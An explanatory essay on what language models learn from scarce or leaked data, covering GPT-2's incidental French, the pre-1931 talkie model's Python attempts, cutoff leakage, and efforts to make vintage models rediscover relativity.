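A filter also leaves behind some of the material it is meant to remove. In 2019 OpenAI removed non-English web pages from the training text of its model GPT-2, but some French survived inside English pages, for instance in quotations with a translation beside them. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text (0.025%).

GPT-2 picked up some basic French anyway. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's paper on the model, reports that it scored 11.5 out of 100 for translating French into English, measured by overlap with human translations. The best system at the time that had learned without sentences paired with their translations scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than looking up each word in a dictionary.

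GPT-2's French shows how little text a model may need when it already knows something similar. The model still learned from French text and did not have to infer what was missing. English and French share an alphabet, thousands of words and most everyday concepts, so English was probably a very helpful soft prerequisite. Similarly, a model that knows the related science could learn more from a few documents that filtering missed about a dangerous subject than a model that doesn't.

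### A model from 1930

A model that lacks a concept may give no sign that anything is wrong. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese, the old written language of China. Its explanations of the internet and Bitcoin were grammatically flawless but completely wrong. The first read like Qing-dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and the second relied on ancient rules for ritual jade.

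To find out whether such a model could learn a missing concept, researchers can try to teach it one. The best-known attempt used talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Electronic digital computers and programming languages did not exist then, but people had already written plenty about algebra, ciphers and calculating machines.

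The researchers gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind a standard set of short exercises in Python, a modern programming language. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new function for the model to complete. A model passed an exercise if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. The researchers also tested a "modern twin" of each model, which had the same design but was trained on text from the web.

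The models trained on old text did far worse than matching models whose training data included code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to one of the examples.

The most interesting success involved a simple cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The model had to write the function that decodes it. It wrote a correct decoder by copying the encoding line and changing only the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign.

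Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That is plausible, since any old arithmetic book explains that subtraction undoes addition. But with 100 attempts, luck is also a serious possibility. A model that makes the right change only 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of solving the exercise at least once.

The writer Robin Sloan (2026) is harsher in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, arguing that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble but that talkie can't, or "not really". The comparison is a little unfair, because a person would have weeks of practice, while talkie had only a few examples in a prompt, with no change to its weights. A fairer test would train talkie further on Python and measure how much code it needed to reach a fixed standard. Repeating the test on a model that knows about computers but has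 never seen code would show how much the concept of a computer helps.

If no programming text leaked into the training data, the experiment shows that a model can write a correct program from examples without having read about computers or code in pretraining. But the programs were so simple that the model may not have needed any concept of a program to write them. The examples in the prompt were also a short lesson in Python, so talkie was learning from them rather than working it out from what it had read in pretraining.

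The gap between the twins reflects the lower quality of the old text as well as its lack of computers, because software had to read the text from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Some automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. On tests of general knowledge, talkie was well behind its twin, and removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tasks.

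### Text from after the cutoff

Some later text did leak into the training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt. It could have guessed this, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but it also named the Agricultural Adjustment Act, a 1930s law that it could not have guessed. The 13-billion-weight version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, Zhang Jiaxin reports that it sometimes answers questions from the 1950s correctly.

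Leaks happen when a library records the wrong date for a book or an old book comes with a modern introduction. The developers filtered the text with a program that looks for phrases from later periods, but they admit that it was imperfect. The ten megabytes of French in GPT-2's training text suggest why a small leak could matter. That amount is a few million tokens, or roughly a thousandth of a percent of talkie's training text. None of the leaks Levine and colleagues describe concerned programming, but a programming leak of that size would be easy to miss.

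Later projects have tried harder to keep modern text out. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They also worried about the later training stage that teaches a model to converse, because developers often use a modern model to write or judge the answers. Talkie's developers did so, and an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists after this stage. The answers in TypewriterLM's practice conversations could use only words from an old source text and common words such as "the". Researchers used a modern language model to sort the books by date for *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff.

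To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising models found short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025:

surprise = (bits of loss on the description) / (length of the description in bytes)

Models trained on old text assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs. A modern Llama model predicted descriptions from the whole period about equally well, so the later ones aren't simply harder to predict. The cutoffs did limit what the models learned, but the test averages over many events, so information about a few later ones could still have leaked into the training text.

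These models are all weak. The table shows their scores on a test of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | Training text ends | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

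So Talkie is only slightly better at these questions than the largest GPT-2, a much smaller model. Its developers planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-weight version among the largest models of its kind.

### Rediscovering relativity

A model that formed a new concept without a teacher would be stronger evidence than one that imitates Python. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on everything written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version, in which an AI system has to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs on its own.

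According to Zhang, the independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar, training a model on text from before 1900 in the hope that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla gave the model descriptions of experimental results, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But it mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without seeming to grasp how the phenomena were related.

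One good sentence among many bad ones is weak evidence of a discovery, because the person who picks it out already knows the answer. Hla also helped the model by choosing which observations the prompts asked it to explain. But the failures are also weak evidence that a model can't make such a discovery, because a small model trained on poor scans might fail even at physics that was in its books.

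Plentiful data doesn't guarantee success either. Zhang also describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it inferred a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. GPT-3.5 had recovered rules such as "divide by 3" from examples, but its training data must have contained those rules many times.

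Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that such failures have a structural cause. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case, as when a user works out from two family facts that Wyatt is Camila's child.
- *Induction* finds a rule from many cases, as GPT-3.5 did with its functions.
- *Abduction* proposes a new explanation, such as Einstein's idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

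Einstein had very little data that Newton's theory couldn't explain, so Zahavy thinks induction could not have produced general relativity. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory's assumptions either, because deduction has to start from assumptions. Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it could not make the "jump" to the assumptions themselves.

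This argument explains why missing facts and missing concepts might differ, but it rests on one historical case and doesn't establish that models can't form concepts. Some evidence suggests they can. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, because the AI introduced new abstractions on a small scale instead of just searching through possibilities. The AI also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, so whether it made a jump in Zahavy's sense depends on how large a jump has to be.

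The claim is hard to test directly because the strongest models were all trained on text about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that telling one of them to pretend it is 1911 doesn't work reliably, since later knowledge can still affect its answers indirectly. The models that lack this knowledge are small, and the supply of old text limits how large they can get. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.
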